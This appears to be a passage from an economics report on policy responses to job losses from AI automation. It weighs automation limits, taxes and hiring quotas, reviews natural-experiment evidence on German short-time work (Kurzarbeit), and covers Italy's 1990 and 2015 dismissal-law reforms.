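The layoff trap model can also justify a ban if the government cares about wages as well as profits. In the worked example, a government that puts at least a third of the weight on workers' income and the rest on profits should prohibit automation. If AI were free, the threshold would rise to just under half. But this calculation assumes the government has no other way to help workers, and again leaves out lower prices.

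### Slowing automation to keep wages up

In Korinek's extreme case, where machines can do any work, wages collapse even if everybody has a job. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what would happen if society declined to automate some tasks. Production in the model requires many kinds of task that cannot easily replace one another. As long as enough of them need a person, labour is scarce and wages stay high. If automation outruns the supply of capital, wages can collapse before machines can do every task.

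Suppose a government limits automation so that wages grow as fast as possible in the long run. It would not freeze automation. Write *σ* for how easily one task can replace another (it is below 1 in the model) and *G* for the growth rate that saving can sustain. The share of tasks that need a person should then shrink each year at the rate

*(1 − σ) × G*

and wages will grow at *G*. If *G* is 5% and *σ* is 0.5, the share should shrink by 2.5% a year. With slower automation, capital would have too few tasks to work on, and wages would grow more slowly along with output. If the share shrank by 5% a year, wages would not grow at all. At the best rate, fewer than half of the original tasks would still need a person after 30 years, so a fixed list of protected occupations would soon be too long.

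Korinek and Suh simulate a government limit on automation in a scenario where AI can do everything within 20 years. For the first 14 years the limit has no effect because the technology advances slowly enough to stay within it. After that the government holds automation back, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually approaches 100% of what the economy could produce.

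Output continues to grow under this policy, so people do not get poorer, but the unrestricted economy grows far faster. The larger the difference, the easier it would be to pay people directly instead. Once output under the limit is only a tenth of what it would be without the limit, a tenth of the unrestricted economy's output would match everything that people have under the limit. The remaining argument for the limit is political, because workers may not trust a future government to pay them that tenth.

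Some jobs may stay human because customers want them to. Korinek and Juelfs call these nostalgic jobs and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. Such jobs last only if people can tell a human from a machine, prefer the human even when the machine has a better record, and have enough income to pay for one. If all three conditions hold, the job survives without a staffing rule. If they don't, a rule can guarantee a human judge, even for litigants who would prefer a machine, but it cannot give them the money to pay.

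### Work for its own sake

Once wages fall below the cost of living, the remaining case for a mandate is what work provides besides output and pay. Korinek and Juelfs ask how to divide work and income to maximise total wellbeing. They find that as machines produce more, it is best to phase out work, starting with people who produce little and do not enjoy their jobs, because these people's free time is worth more than their output. A mandate that protects the jobs AI does most cheaply would tend to keep these same people at work.

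Whether a particular job should be automated depends on how much money would make up for losing it. Consider a clerk who earns $40,000 and would be just as happy with $30,000 and no job. If AI can do the work for less than $10,000, the employer can pay the clerk $30,000 to leave and still save money, and the clerk is no worse off. Another clerk might need $50,000 to give up the same job. That is more than the salary, so no such deal is possible, and this clerk should keep working even if AI is free.

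Korinek and Juelfs suspect that most people resemble the first clerk, because Gallup found that nearly 85% of employees worldwide, and 65% in the United States, are not engaged at work. This is weak evidence, because an employee who is not engaged may still depend on the job for companionship and a daily routine.

Someone like the second clerk doesn't obviously need a mandate, since a person with another source of income could keep the job by accepting lower pay. Public support makes sense where people undervalue work. Their jobs may benefit others, through social ties or political stability, or may benefit them in ways they overlook. Korinek and Juelfs derive the best subsidy for a person's work, which in words is

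*subsidy = (benefit to others + benefit the worker overlooks) ÷ value to the worker of an extra dollar*

This formula does not include the price of AI, so this reason for supporting work need not weaken as the cost gap grows. The subsidy should even rise as people get richer, because an extra dollar then matters less to them.

It is unclear how large these benefits are, or even whether they are positive. Commuting congests roads, and working for status makes others feel poorer. A survey by Brand (2015), which Korinek and Juelfs cite, found that people who lose their jobs suffer worse health and more family disruption, and that their children do worse at school. Yet retirement makes people happier on average. Some of the harm from job loss may therefore come from being expected to work, and it might fade if most people stopped working. Korinek and Juelfs would support jobs for those who want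 them during the transition. In the long run they favour a basic income with no duty to work, though they only conjecture that society could replace the other benefits of work.

### A tax or a headcount quota

Korinek and Juelfs briefly consider requiring firms to hire a certain number of workers per million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. Suppose the requirement is five workers and the penalty is $30,000 for each missing worker. A firm that employs nobody would pay $150,000 per million dollars of profit, the same as a 15% tax on profits. To avoid the penalty, a firm would be willing to pay up to $30,000 to a worker with nothing useful to do. It would also have a reason to make the job pleasant, because people accept lower pay for work they enjoy.

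A strict quota gives firms no such way out, which matters when firms differ. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume identical firms, but their equations extend easily to two kinds. The industry in this example has many firms, half like firm A, which integrates AI easily (*k* = 0.7), and half like firm B, which does not (*k* = 1.75). Each firm starts with 100 jobs, and the other numbers come from the earlier worked example. The gains below are for one firm of each kind, in units of one worker's wage, compared with no automation.

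| Rule | Jobs automated at A | Jobs automated at B | Gain before tax | Tax | Gain after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax of 0.35 per automated job | 50 | 20 | 12.25 | 24.5 | −12.25 |
| Quota of 65 people per firm | 35 | 35 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

The tax and the quota both keep 130 of the 200 jobs, but under the quota firm A has to employ 15 people whose work AI could easily do, while firm B automates 15 tasks at a high cost. The quota still achieves more than three quarters of the possible gain. If firms could trade their obligations, A would pay B to employ 15 people in its place, and the quota would do as well as the tax.

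The owners would prefer the quota because the tax takes twice as much as they gain from restraint. Unless the government returns the money, the tax leaves them worse off than with no rule. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that an equal rebate to every firm would give identical firms the full benefit of acting together, but would rather spend the revenue on displaced workers. In this example, the 70 people who lose their jobs have a combined income shortfall of 49 wages. The tax would cover half of that, while a quota would raise no money for them.

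As AI gets cheaper, a fixed tax preserves fewer jobs, while a fixed quota preserves the same number at a growing cost. If the cost of AI falls from 0.3 to 0.1, firms paying the same tax automate 110 jobs instead of 70. The quota still keeps 130 people in work, but its shortfall against the tax grows from about 3 wages to 7. To keep 130 jobs with a tax, the government would have to raise it from 0.35 to 0.55, an increase equal to the fall in the cost of AI.

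New firms complicate both employment quotas and automation taxes. A quota based on past headcount does not bind new firms, because they have none. A quota based on profit misses entrants that make losses for years, although one based on revenue would catch them. A tax on each replaced worker also misses entrants, because they have replaced nobody. A tax on AI use reaches entrants but can push that use abroad.

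*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) argues against taxing tokens, the units of text that AI models generate, but finds that a tax on robots works without leakage because robots are physical. This ranking depends on how the paper assumes work is divided between software and robots, and on the robots staying where they are. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination, or border charges like those some governments have designed for carbon. Staffing rules for work that must happen where the customer is, such as classroom teaching, are harder to escape by moving abroad.

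## Natural experiments on short-time work

Economists can sometimes measure what firms would have done without a mandate or a subsidy, rather than assume it as they must in a model. They can do this when an accident of timing or law gives money to one group of firms but not to a similar group. Rules aimed at AI are too new for such natural experiments, but short-time work has allowed several because governments have used it through many recessions and keep changing the terms.

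### How Kurzarbeit works

In the German scheme, the unemployment insurance fund pays the allowance that replaces part of the lost pay. An employer can introduce short hours only with a collective agreement, a deal with the works council or the consent of individual employees, according to *Arbeits- und sozialversicherungsrechtliche Aspekte der Kurzarbeit* (2026), a guide from the Bavarian business association vbw.

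The firm then reports the shortfall of work to the federal employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit. *Kurzarbeitergeld als versicherungsfremde Leistung?* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service, lists the conditions. The shortfall must have economic causes and be temporary and unavoidable. Each month, at least a third of the workforce must lose more than 10% of their gross pay. Employees already under notice of dismissal are not eligible.

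The allowance is 60% of lost take-home pay, or 67% for employees with a child. Suppose an employee without children earns €3,000 a month before deductions and €2,100 after, and the firm halves the hours. Take-home pay might fall to €1,200. The allowance adds €540, which is 60% of the lost €900, so the employee ends up with €1,740, or 83% of usual take-home pay.

The firm still owes health, care and pension contributions for the hours nobody works. It pays both its own share and the employee's, on 80% of the lost gross pay. If the combined rate is 40%, that comes to €480 a month in this example. The government can refund these contributions in a crisis, as it did in 2009 and 2020. During the pandemic it also raised the allowance for employees who had lost at least half their pay. Those without children got 70% from the fourth month and 80% from the seventh, under the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's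 *Weisung 202005010*.

A firm can normally use the scheme for up to 12 months, and can start again after a three-month break if it still qualifies. The government may raise the limit to 24 months by ordinance when labour market conditions are exceptional. The money comes from unemployment insurance contributions of 2.6% of pay, which employers and employees split equally.

Nearly 6 million people, more than a sixth of employees with social insurance, received Germany's short-time work allowance in April and May 2020, as Walwei (2026) reports in *Instrumente der Arbeitsmarkt- und Wirtschaftspolitik während der Corona-Pandemie*. They had lost just over half their hours on average, so the scheme supported the equivalent of about 3 million full-time jobs. German output fell by 4.1% that year, but the number of people in work fell by only 0.7%.

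By August 2026 the number of recipients had fallen to 98,000, less than 0.3% of employees, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Arbeitsmarkt im Oktober 2026* (2026). That was about 66,000 fewer than a year earlier, even though the German labour market was still weak and almost 3 million people were unemployed.

### The surprise extension of 2012

The headline figures from 2020 cannot show how many jobs would have disappeared without the subsidy. For that, somebody has to find similar firms that did not get it. Brinkmann, Jäger, Kuhn, Saidi and Wolter (2025), in *Short-Time Work Extensions*, found a suitable case in an abrupt change of the German rules. Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter (2026), in *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern*, describe the design and its results. (Wolter worked on both texts. All three authors belong to the IAB, the research institute of the federal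 employment agency.)

In 2012 firms could use short-time work for at most six months. The press did not treat a longer limit as a real possibility until late November, but within days the government had decided on 12 months. Firms that had started short-time work by May had just used up their six months and got no more, while those that had started in June or later could use it for up to a year. Firms in neither group could have known about the extension when they started, so comparing the two groups should show what the extra months achieved.

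Short-time work had no measurable effect on employment. Over the first 18 months, employees of the two groups of firms were about equally likely to have a job, and the difference was never statistically distinguishable from zero. No difference appeared later either, up to 48 months after short-time work began.

After 48 months, however, wages had grown by five percentage points more in the firms with the longer limit. Employees of the other firms could make up the whole difference by changing employers. Fitzenberger and colleagues conclude that the extension mostly gave firms a windfall, which they passed on to their staff as higher pay.

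This is a clean comparison, but it measures only the effect of months seven to twelve, not the first six. The timing also matters a great deal, because Germany entered a long boom instead of the deep recession that many people feared the euro crisis would cause. Firms in a boom have little reason to dismiss trained staff, with or without a subsidy. Fitzenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result harder to apply to the more serious weakness of the 2020s.

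They also report that about 6% of firms on short-time work between 2009 and 2018 used the scheme for as long as they could. Employment fell by around five percentage points while firms were receiving support. Firms that stopped early made up the loss within a year, but those that reached the limit kept shrinking after support ended, mostly because workers left for other employers. Workers in the two groups became unemployed at similar rates.

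Fitzenberger and colleagues infer that long use of short-time work delays reallocation, which is plausible because many of these people evidently could find other work. But the firms that reached the limit were probably in worse trouble to begin with, so they might have shrunk in the same way after a shorter subsidy. The 2012 comparison does not have this weakness and is the better evidence.

### Studies that found many jobs saved

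Research on other countries has found much larger effects. In *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (2023), Giupponi and Landais studied an Italian scheme open only to firms with more than 15 employees in certain industries. This let them compare firms on either side of the size threshold, in industries with and without access, before and after the 2008 financial crisis. Firms that joined the scheme cut hours per employee by about 40%, and their headcount was higher by a similar percentage than it would otherwise have been.

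These gains largely disappeared when the subsidy ended, because many Italian firms were still in the slump. Less productive firms were also more likely to join the scheme. Other firms found it harder to grow in places where many workers were on it.

Short-time work had better results in Switzerland. Each canton decides whether to approve a firm's application, and some are stricter than others. *Short-Time Work and Unemployment in and after the Great Recession* (Kopp and Siegenthaler, 2021) uses these differences to compare approved applicants with rejected ones. The approved firms dismissed fewer people, and they did not just postpone the dismissals. The savings on unemployment benefits may have been large enough to pay for the scheme.

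In France, the effect of short-time work depended on how much revenue a firm had lost. Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux (2021), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work*, used geographical differences in how readily firms took up the scheme during the same recession. The scheme saved jobs in firms whose revenue had collapsed, especially those heavily in debt. Firms with milder losses took the money and cut hours but would have kept their staff anyway.

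The French result explains much of why the other studies disagree. A subsidy can only save a job that would otherwise have been lost. If it costs €5,000 per worker and one subsidised worker in five would have been dismissed without it, each saved job costs €25,000. If only one in fifty would have been dismissed, each saved job costs €250,000, and a study of the average firm may well detect no effect. Italian firms after 2008 were short of cash and orders, and many of their jobs were at risk. Few jobs were at risk in German firms by the time they reached their seventh month of support in 2012 and 2013.

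The studies also measure different things. Kopp and Siegenthaler compare support with no support, whereas Brinkmann and his co-authors compare a long period of support with a shorter one. Both findings could be true, since support may save many jobs in the first few months and none in the next few. Firms that can recover will often have done so by then, and a subsidy cannot do much for the rest.

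These comparisons between firms cannot fully capture the effects of short-time work on the rest of the economy. In *The Employment and Output Effects of Short-Time Work in Germany*, Cooper, Meyer and Schott (2017) tried to capture them by fitting a simulated economy to data on German firms. In their simulation, short-time work held down unemployment in the 2009 recession but also reduced output, because workers stayed in firms that had little for them to do and firms that wanted to grow had more trouble filling vacancies. This result depends on the model's assumptions in a way that the Swiss result does not, but it is consistent with what Giupponi and Landais saw in Italian local labour markets.

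Windfall effects were probably large during the pandemic too. Walwei cites a survey in which a considerable share of employees thought their employer had claimed money it did not need, along with administrative data consistent with this, but does not estimate the total windfall.

### Temporary and lasting shocks

Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre (2022) draw a rule for policy from this research in *Should We Insure Workers or Jobs During Recessions?* They argue that an experienced employee and their firm can usually produce more together than either could by starting again with someone else. In a slump, the firm may dismiss the employee even though both would gain from waiting, because it has run out of cash or the two have failed to agree on shorter hours. The firm also doesn't bear the full cost of the dismissal, since unemployment insurance supports the employee afterward.

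Short-time work subsidizes firms to keep employees through a slump, which helps only if orders return. If they don't, the subsidy has kept employees from moving to firms that have work. Unemployment insurance is better for lasting shocks because it supports workers without tying them to their old jobs. Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre argue that governments should use both. In 2020, European governments relied heavily on short-time work, while the United States relied more on unemployment benefits, alongside forgivable loans to small firms under the Paycheck Protection Program.

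The value of short-time work depends on how long the slump lasts and whether the work returns. In an invented example, replacing an experienced worker costs €15,000 in recruitment, training and lost output, while keeping the worker half idle wastes €1,000 of work a month that another firm could have used. Supporting the worker through a six-month slump then costs €6,000 and saves €15,000. Over 24 months, the support costs €24,000, which is more than it saves. If there is only a 40% chance that the work will return, the expected saving falls to €6,000, so even six months of support only breaks even.

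The €1,000 varies with economic conditions, though. In April 2020 hardly any hotel or restaurant was recruiting, so the idle worker could not have produced much elsewhere, and waiting cost the economy very little. The same wait would be expensive in a boom.

### The German dispute over 24 months

Germany has been debating this distinction. In December 2024, the government doubled the limit on short-time work from 12 to 24 months until the end of 2025. A year later, it proposed keeping the longer limit for 2026 and asked interested organizations for comments.

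The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf einer Vierten Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025) summarised the government's aim as giving firms certainty in a weak economy with high geopolitical risks. According to the draft ordinance, without the extension, trained employees would become unemployed and firms would have to recruit and train new ones once the work returned.

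Fitzenberger and colleagues objected that this assumes the work will return. They consider the weakness of German industry mainly structural. Production in cars, chemicals and machinery had been falling for years, energy was expensive, and Chinese competitors had caught up. The IAB expected industry to lose 132,000 jobs in 2025 and another 74,000 in 2026. In a structural crisis, they argue, longer support can preserve jobs and business models that have no future. They concede that nobody can be sure until afterwards whether a shock is temporary or structural.

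They also expected that skilled people who lost their jobs would soon find others once the economy recovered, because Germany's workforce is ageing and skills are scarce. That argument now looks weaker. In October 2026 the employment agency had 654,000 registered vacancies for 2.96 million unemployed people. Many vacancies are never registered with the agency, but these figures give little reason to think that an industrial worker can leave a failing firm without risk.

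The employers' confederation agreed with the IAB, even though its members receive the subsidy. According to BDA's *Kurzarbeitergeld löst keine strukturellen Probleme* (2025), short-time work in a structural crisis prolongs a standstill and ties up workers whom other firms need. The insurance fund may also pay twice, first for short hours and then for unemployment. The fund's reserves were already gone, and the confederation feared higher contributions, half of which employers pay.

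In its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums für Arbeit und Soziales* (2025), the trade union confederation DGB welcomed the extension, arguing that short-time work preserves know-how and costs the economy less than unemployment. It put the additional cost at about €180 million and wanted the government to consider covering this from the federal budget. The employment agency called the government's decision understandable and estimated the cost at €100 million to €180 million, but could not predict how many firms would use the additional months.

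Germany's cabinet adopted the extension on 17 December 2025. Unions had warned that more people might soon need short-time work, but in August 2026 the number of recipients was about 40% lower than a year earlier. This drop doesn't show whether the unions were wrong, because firms may have recovered or may have given up and cut the jobs. Germany did have 211,000 fewer people in work in September 2026 than a year earlier.

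The 24-month limit expires on 31 December 2026, after which the maximum returns to 12 months, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Weisung 202512020 vom 19.12.2025* (2025). This also applies to firms partway through their 24 months, so a firm that has already had 12 will get no more. A late change remains possible, since the government adopted the last extension only two weeks before the previous one ran out.

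The episode helps explain how long temporary support lasts. The government renewed the subsidy against the advice of its employment researchers and the employers' confederation, at least partly because the annual cost was small and the people who would have lost it were easy to identify. But it did so for only one year at a time. Ministers have to act to continue a measure that expires, whereas a permanent entitlement continues until someone removes it.

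### Training, and charging the heaviest users

Hardly anyone uses the idle hours of short-time work for training, though that is the obvious idea if the scheme is to help in a lasting crisis. Fitzenberger and colleagues report that in the summer and autumn of 2020, only 5% of employees on short-time work received training during the lost hours, and only 10% of firms on the scheme used those hours for training. From early 2022 to mid-2024, the government refunded part of the social contributions if employees trained while on short hours, but few firms took up the offer.

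Company training in general fell sharply during the pandemic, and Walwei notes that suitable digital courses were often missing. Firms may also have little to gain from putting short-time workers through long courses, even outside a pandemic. A firm that hopes for new orders wants its workers available at short notice, and one that expects no new orders would be paying to train them for another employer.

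Fitzenberger and colleagues would therefore strengthen the incentives, or make training a condition of support that lasts longer than about six months. France and Spain combined short-time work with training more successfully during the pandemic. Spain also gave people incentives to move to a new employer while still on the scheme, but there is no solid evidence yet on whether that worked. Germany has begun to move in this direction. In July 2026, the government set out to make it easier for people with secure jobs in struggling industries to try out new ones, according to Tageblatt's *Beschäftigte sollen leichter neue Jobs erproben können* (2026). In November, the cabinet agreed to allow fixed-term contracts of up to four years, as Stuttgarter Zeitung reported in *Änderungen beim Arbeitsrecht* (2026).

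The other proposal is experience rating, under which a firm that uses short-time work a lot in bad times has to repay some of the money or pay higher contributions once conditions are normal again. American firms already finance unemployment insurance in roughly this way. Both Walwei and Fitzenberger et al. suggest it as a way to limit windfall effects.

Experience rating turns part of the subsidy into a loan. A firm that would have kept its staff anyway has less reason to apply, because it will have to repay some of the money. A firm that is short of cash but expects to recover will still apply, because it can repay later. A firm that doesn't expect to want its workers back will not borrow to keep them. This sorting works well in a recession, but it would also exclude most firms that are replacing people with AI.

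### Short-time work for jobs that AI takes over

Ordinary Kurzarbeit would not cover most of these jobs even now, because it requires the loss of work to be temporary and unavoidable. When an insurer automates its claims handling, the loss is not temporary, and it is hard to call unavoidable because the insurer chose to buy the software.

German law has a separate allowance for permanent losses, *Transfer-Kurzarbeitergeld*, which would fit the insurer much better. It pays the same rates, but the employees move into a separate unit, often an outside company set up for the purpose. The employer has to suggest new jobs to them and should offer training to those who lack skills. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that the aim is to preserve people's chances of employment, not their old jobs. Support lasts at most 12 months and cannot be extended. German law thus already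 separates permanent losses from temporary ones, as Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre recommend.

A government could let firms use the ordinary short-time work scheme for automated work without a time limit. The evidence gives little reason to expect this to save many jobs. In France, the subsidy saved jobs in firms that were running out of money. A firm that automates successfully is usually not short of money, and it dismisses people because it no longer needs them. Other firms will lose customers to competitors that use AI, and their situation will be closer to that of the hard-hit French firms. A subsidy could keep their staff in work for a while, but the jobs would probably disappear once it ended, as in Italy.

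The firm's own share of the cost is a further obstacle. If AI took over all the work of the employee on €3,000, to use that example again, the allowance would be €1,260 a month, and the firm would owe around €960 in contributions for somebody with nothing to do. It would pay this only if dismissal cost even more. The government could refund the contributions, but then the public would be paying for everything. The employee would receive 60% of take-home pay, the same rate as German unemployment benefit, so short-time work at zero hours would be hard to tell apart from unemployment, except that the employee would still formally have an employer.

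If AI takes over only part of each job, firms could share out the remaining hours, which is what short-time work does best, but it would be hard to fund year after year. A full-time employee on €3,000 and the employer together pay €78 a month into the fund, so one colleague on half hours uses up the contributions of about seven people. If everybody earned this salary, the present contribution rate could support at most 13% of employees on half hours, and only if the fund paid no unemployment benefit. The share was higher in the spring of 2020, which Germany could afford because the fund had savings and the emergency was short.

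Short-time work also does very little to protect hiring. Walwei reports that during the pandemic firms hired fewer people, and the unemployed and first-time job seekers found it harder to find work. Firms kept on fewer of their temporary staff, and the risk of long-term unemployment rose markedly. The pandemic caused much of this, but a firm that is paying people for short hours has a reason not to recruit. A firm that shrinks only by not replacing people who leave never needs to apply for short-time work.

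A short subsidy could be valuable in one situation. Firms can misjudge what AI can do, and some will dismiss people they later want back. A few months of reduced hours would let such a firm test the software before it loses its experienced staff. Six months might be enough, but 24 would be too long. AI is improving so quickly that after two years the firm would be testing a very different system, and the chance that it wants its staff back would probably have fallen.

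Pervasive automation would weaken the main objection to long support, as it would the objection to a dismissal tax, because idle workers would have few better jobs to go to. But they would also have no old job to return to. The allowance would then be income support for people who happened to be employed when the AI arrived, and a government that wanted to provide income support would have no good reason to leave out everyone else.

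## Reform studies of European dismissal law

Economists have measured the effects of dismissal law much as they have those of short-time work, by comparing firms affected by a change in the law with unaffected firms. Italy has been especially useful because its law has long treated small firms more leniently than large ones, and its reforms have changed the rules for only one of the two groups.

### Two ways to compare firms

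From 1970, an Italian firm with more than 15 employees that unfairly dismissed a worker had to take them back and pay their lost wages. Smaller firms were exempt. The simplest way to measure the rule's effect is to compare firms just below the threshold with firms just above it, which should otherwise be much alike.

But firms choose their size, and an employer who worries about dismissal cases can stop growing at 15 employees. *A Tale of Comprehensive Labor Market Reforms* (Boeri and Garibaldi, 2019) cites a study by Schivardi and Torrini in which a firm's probability of growing falls by two percentage points near the threshold. The effect is modest, but it means firms on either side of the threshold may differ in ways other than the law that applies to them.

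A change in the law allows a better comparison. Suppose, to invent some figures, that small firms hire 40 people per 100 jobs in the year before a reform and 33 in the year after it. Large firms, whose rules stay the same, go from 30 to 27. The estimated effect of the reform is

*(33 − 40) − (27 − 30) = −4*

The three hires that large firms lost show the effect of the economy on all firms. The other four hires that small firms lost are the effect of the reform, which therefore reduced hiring in small firms by 10%. Economists can make the same comparison between regions or industries if the law changes in only some of them. In each case they have to assume that, without the reform, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

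The result is also only a difference between small and large firms. If large firms hire the people whom small firms no longer hire, the comparison overstates the reform's effect on the whole economy.

### Italy's 1990 reform

In 1990 Italy made small firms liable for between 2.5 and 6 months' pay for an unfair dismissal and left the rules for large firms unchanged. Kugler and Pica (2005), in *Effects of Employment Protection on Worker and Job Flows*, studied the reform using social security records from 1986 to 1995 for roughly one in 900 private-sector employees outside agriculture. They excluded firms that, before the reform, had crossed the size threshold separating small from large firms, which reduces the problem of firms choosing their size.

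Hires and separations (departures of any kind) both fell by about 10% in small firms relative to large ones. Changes in firms' headcount became about 15% smaller. The effects were larger in industries where employment had fluctuated more before the reform, as one would expect if dismissal costs were the cause.

*Effects of employment protection on worker and job flows* (Kugler and Pica, 2008), the journal version of the study, reports that the reform had a negligible impact on net employment. It also reports some evidence that fewer small firms started up. It reports no effect on closures, whereas the earlier working paper had found that more small firms closed, possibly to escape the payments.

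These findings fit Bentolila and Bertola's model fairly well. In that model, dismissal costs reduce both hiring and firing and leave average employment roughly unchanged.

Other events could have produced some of these changes. Italy had a deep recession in 1992 and 1993, which may have hit small firms harder. But a recession should have increased separations, and they fell. The government also cut payroll taxes for large firms in 1991, which might explain why small firms hired less by comparison, but not why fewer people left them. A more serious problem is that separations in small firms began to fall in 1989, a year before the law. Kugler and Pica suggest that firms may have seen the reform coming, but small firms may also have already been following a different trend.

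A dismissal cost of a few months' pay thus seems to slow turnover without coming close to stopping it. If 20% of a firm's remaining staff would otherwise leave or lose their jobs each year, half of the original staff would be gone after 3.1 years. If the law cut that rate by a tenth, to 18%, it would take 3.5 years. For a firm that gives each vacated job to AI, the law would delay the loss of half the jobs by about five months.

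The 10% figure could be too low or too high for AI. AI may make staffing needs less stable, and the Italian effects were larger in unstable industries. But firms in those industries often expected to want workers back, unlike a firm that has permanently automated a job.

### The Jobs Act of 2015

Italy moved in the opposite direction with the Jobs Act. By then, courts ordered only about 3,000 reinstatements in a typical year, but Boeri and Garibaldi explain that the possibility still frightened employers. Trials could be long, the firm might have to pay wages for the whole period, and the bill could reach 36 months' pay even for a recent recruit.

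For permanent staff hired from March 2015, the Jobs Act replaced reinstatement after an unfair economic dismissal with a fixed scale of payments. The award was four months' pay during the first two years of service and then rose by two months a year to a maximum of 24. Firms could avoid court by offering about half as much, tax-free, and a worker who accepted gave up the right to sue. People hired before March 2015 in large firms kept their old protection. Small firms saw little change because their maximum payment was already six months' wages.

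A hiring subsidy complicates any study of the reform. From January 2015, employers who hired new permanent staff were exempt for three years from social security contributions of up to €8,060 a year per person. The government reduced the cap to €3,250 for 2016.

The subsidy and the new dismissal rules started two months apart, and the rules mattered mainly to firms above the threshold. Boeri and Garibaldi used these differences to separate the effects of the two measures. Their data cover every private firm that had between 10 and 20 employees at some point around the reform, about 240,000 firms with 6.2 million workers. Permanent hiring rose substantially, and firms converted many more temporary contracts into permanent ones. The effect on dismissals was much smaller and occurred mostly in large firms. The subsidy accounted for most of the additional hiring.

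Boeri and Garibaldi summarise other researchers' estimates of these effects. In the Veneto region, Sestito and Viviano attributed about 40% of permanent hires to the subsidy and only about 5% to the new dismissal rules, though they could observe only the first three months of those rules. Leonardi and Nannicini attributed about a quarter of the two measures' combined effect to the new rules, more than twice the share implied by the Veneto figures. Fana and colleagues, using aggregate data, found no effect on employment growth. Easier dismissal probably encouraged some permanent hiring, but the estimates are consistent with a very small effect.

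The subsidy was worth far more to most employers than the saving on dismissal costs. For somebody earning €24,000, it covered the employer's whole contribution and came to €24,180 over three years, about a year's wages. The employer was certain to receive it from the first day. It would save on dismissal costs only if it later dismissed the person, went to court and lost. If the chance of this was 5% and the bill fell from 36 months' pay to four, the expected saving was 1.6 months' pay.

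The small effect on dismissals is weaker evidence than it looks because the new rules covered only new recruits. A firm that replaced 10% of its staff each year would have had 19% of them on the new contract after two years, and the rest would have been as hard to dismiss as before. Boeri and Garibaldi follow firms only to 2016, too early to see how readily employers would use the new rules once the rules covered most of their staff.

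### Offsetting dismissal costs with a subsidy

The model that Boeri and Garibaldi use to interpret their results also shows how a subsidy could undo the effect of dismissal law on hiring. A firm in the model hires a person whose output would exceed one threshold, and keeps an existing employee as long as output stays above another. Write *S* for severance, *H* for the hiring subsidy, *r* for the annual interest rate and *λ* for how many times a year, on average, something happens that changes what a job is worth. Subtracting one of their equations from the other gives

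*hiring threshold − keeping threshold = (r + λ) × (S − H)*

Suppose severance is one year's wages, there is no subsidy, *r* is 5% and *λ* is 0.1, so a job's value changes once every ten years on average. The hiring and firing thresholds are then 15% of the wage apart. A firm that keeps employees who produce at least 90% of the wage would hire only people who produce at least 105%. If job values changed every two years instead, the gap would be 55% of the wage.

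AI could have this effect on many occupations. Severance that hardly affected hiring when jobs were stable would then discourage it a good deal, even though the law had not changed. (The shocks in the model are as likely to come early as late, and they can raise a job's value as well as lower it. If firms expect AI only to lower it, the problem is worse.)

A subsidy equal to the severance would close the gap completely, but in this example it would cost the government a year's wages for each recruit, and much of the money would go to firms that would have hired anyway. If the Veneto estimate is right and every permanent recruit had drawn the full Italian subsidy for three years, each additional hire would have cost the public about €60,000.

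### Whether protection slows automation

Studies of the two Italian reforms do not settle whether dismissal law slows automation or speeds it up, because they tracked hiring, departures and firm size rather than investment in machines or software. In principle, the law can slow the automation of occupied jobs while making it more attractive to automate vacant ones.

In a country where dismissal costs a full year's pay, a firm must pay €30,000 to dismiss an employee who earns €30,000 a year. If AI can do the work for €25,000 a year, replacing the current employee saves €5,000 a year. The firm would need six years to recover the dismissal cost, so it may well wait to replace the employee.

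Now suppose the job is vacant and AI still costs €33,000 a year. Without the dismissal law, the firm would hire a person for €30,000. But if the firm sees a 50% chance of dismissing that person after three years, the law adds an expected cost of €15,000, or €5,000 a year. This raises the yearly cost of hiring a person to €35,000, so the firm chooses the AI.

Which effect dominates depends on how quickly jobs become vacant. If 8% of employees leave each year, half of the original jobs will have been vacant at least once after a little more than eight years. The law therefore mainly slows automation at first, then increasingly gives employers a reason to automate. A government that judged the law by its first few years would miss the later effect.

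The brake also weakens as AI gets cheaper. Under the Jobs Act's original scale, the time a firm needed to recover a settlement depended on the employee's service and on the cost gap between the person and the AI:

| Years of service | Settlement out of court (months' pay) | Court award if unfair (months' pay) | Months to recover settlement if AI saves 30% of the wage | Months to recover settlement if AI saves 90% |
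|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 40 | 13 |
| 18 | 18 | 24 | 60 | 20 |

Under the old rules, a firm that faced the maximum bill of 36 months' pay would have needed ten years to recover it if AI saved 30% of the employee's pay, and 40 months if it saved 90%. Even the strictest version of the Italian law would not have deterred a confident firm for long once AI had become very cheap, unless the court sent the employee back to work. Reinstatement is the only remedy in this law that larger savings cannot simply offset, though an employer can still offer the employee more money to leave.

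Thresholds push firms toward software in another way. Before 2015, a firm that hired a sixteenth person gave all 16 employees the right to reinstatement. Software does not count as an employee, so a firm could grow by using AI and stay below the threshold. The Jobs Act largely removed this penalty for hiring by moving everyone in a firm that crossed the threshold to the new contract.

If dismissal costs discourage people from starting companies, as Kugler and Pica tentatively found in Italy, they may also delay technologies that spread through new companies, as AI does in Canton's model. But these costs should matter less to companies that run mostly on AI, which have few people to dismiss, than they did to the small Italian firms of 1990, which needed employees from the start.

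### The case for protection

The 1990 results favor dismissal law more than its critics usually acknowledge. People in small firms had more stable jobs, and the number of jobs hardly changed. People looking for work were worse off because they found fewer openings, and so perhaps were those who would have worked for or bought from firms that never started. A country could reasonably accept that tradeoff, particularly if losing a job does lasting damage.

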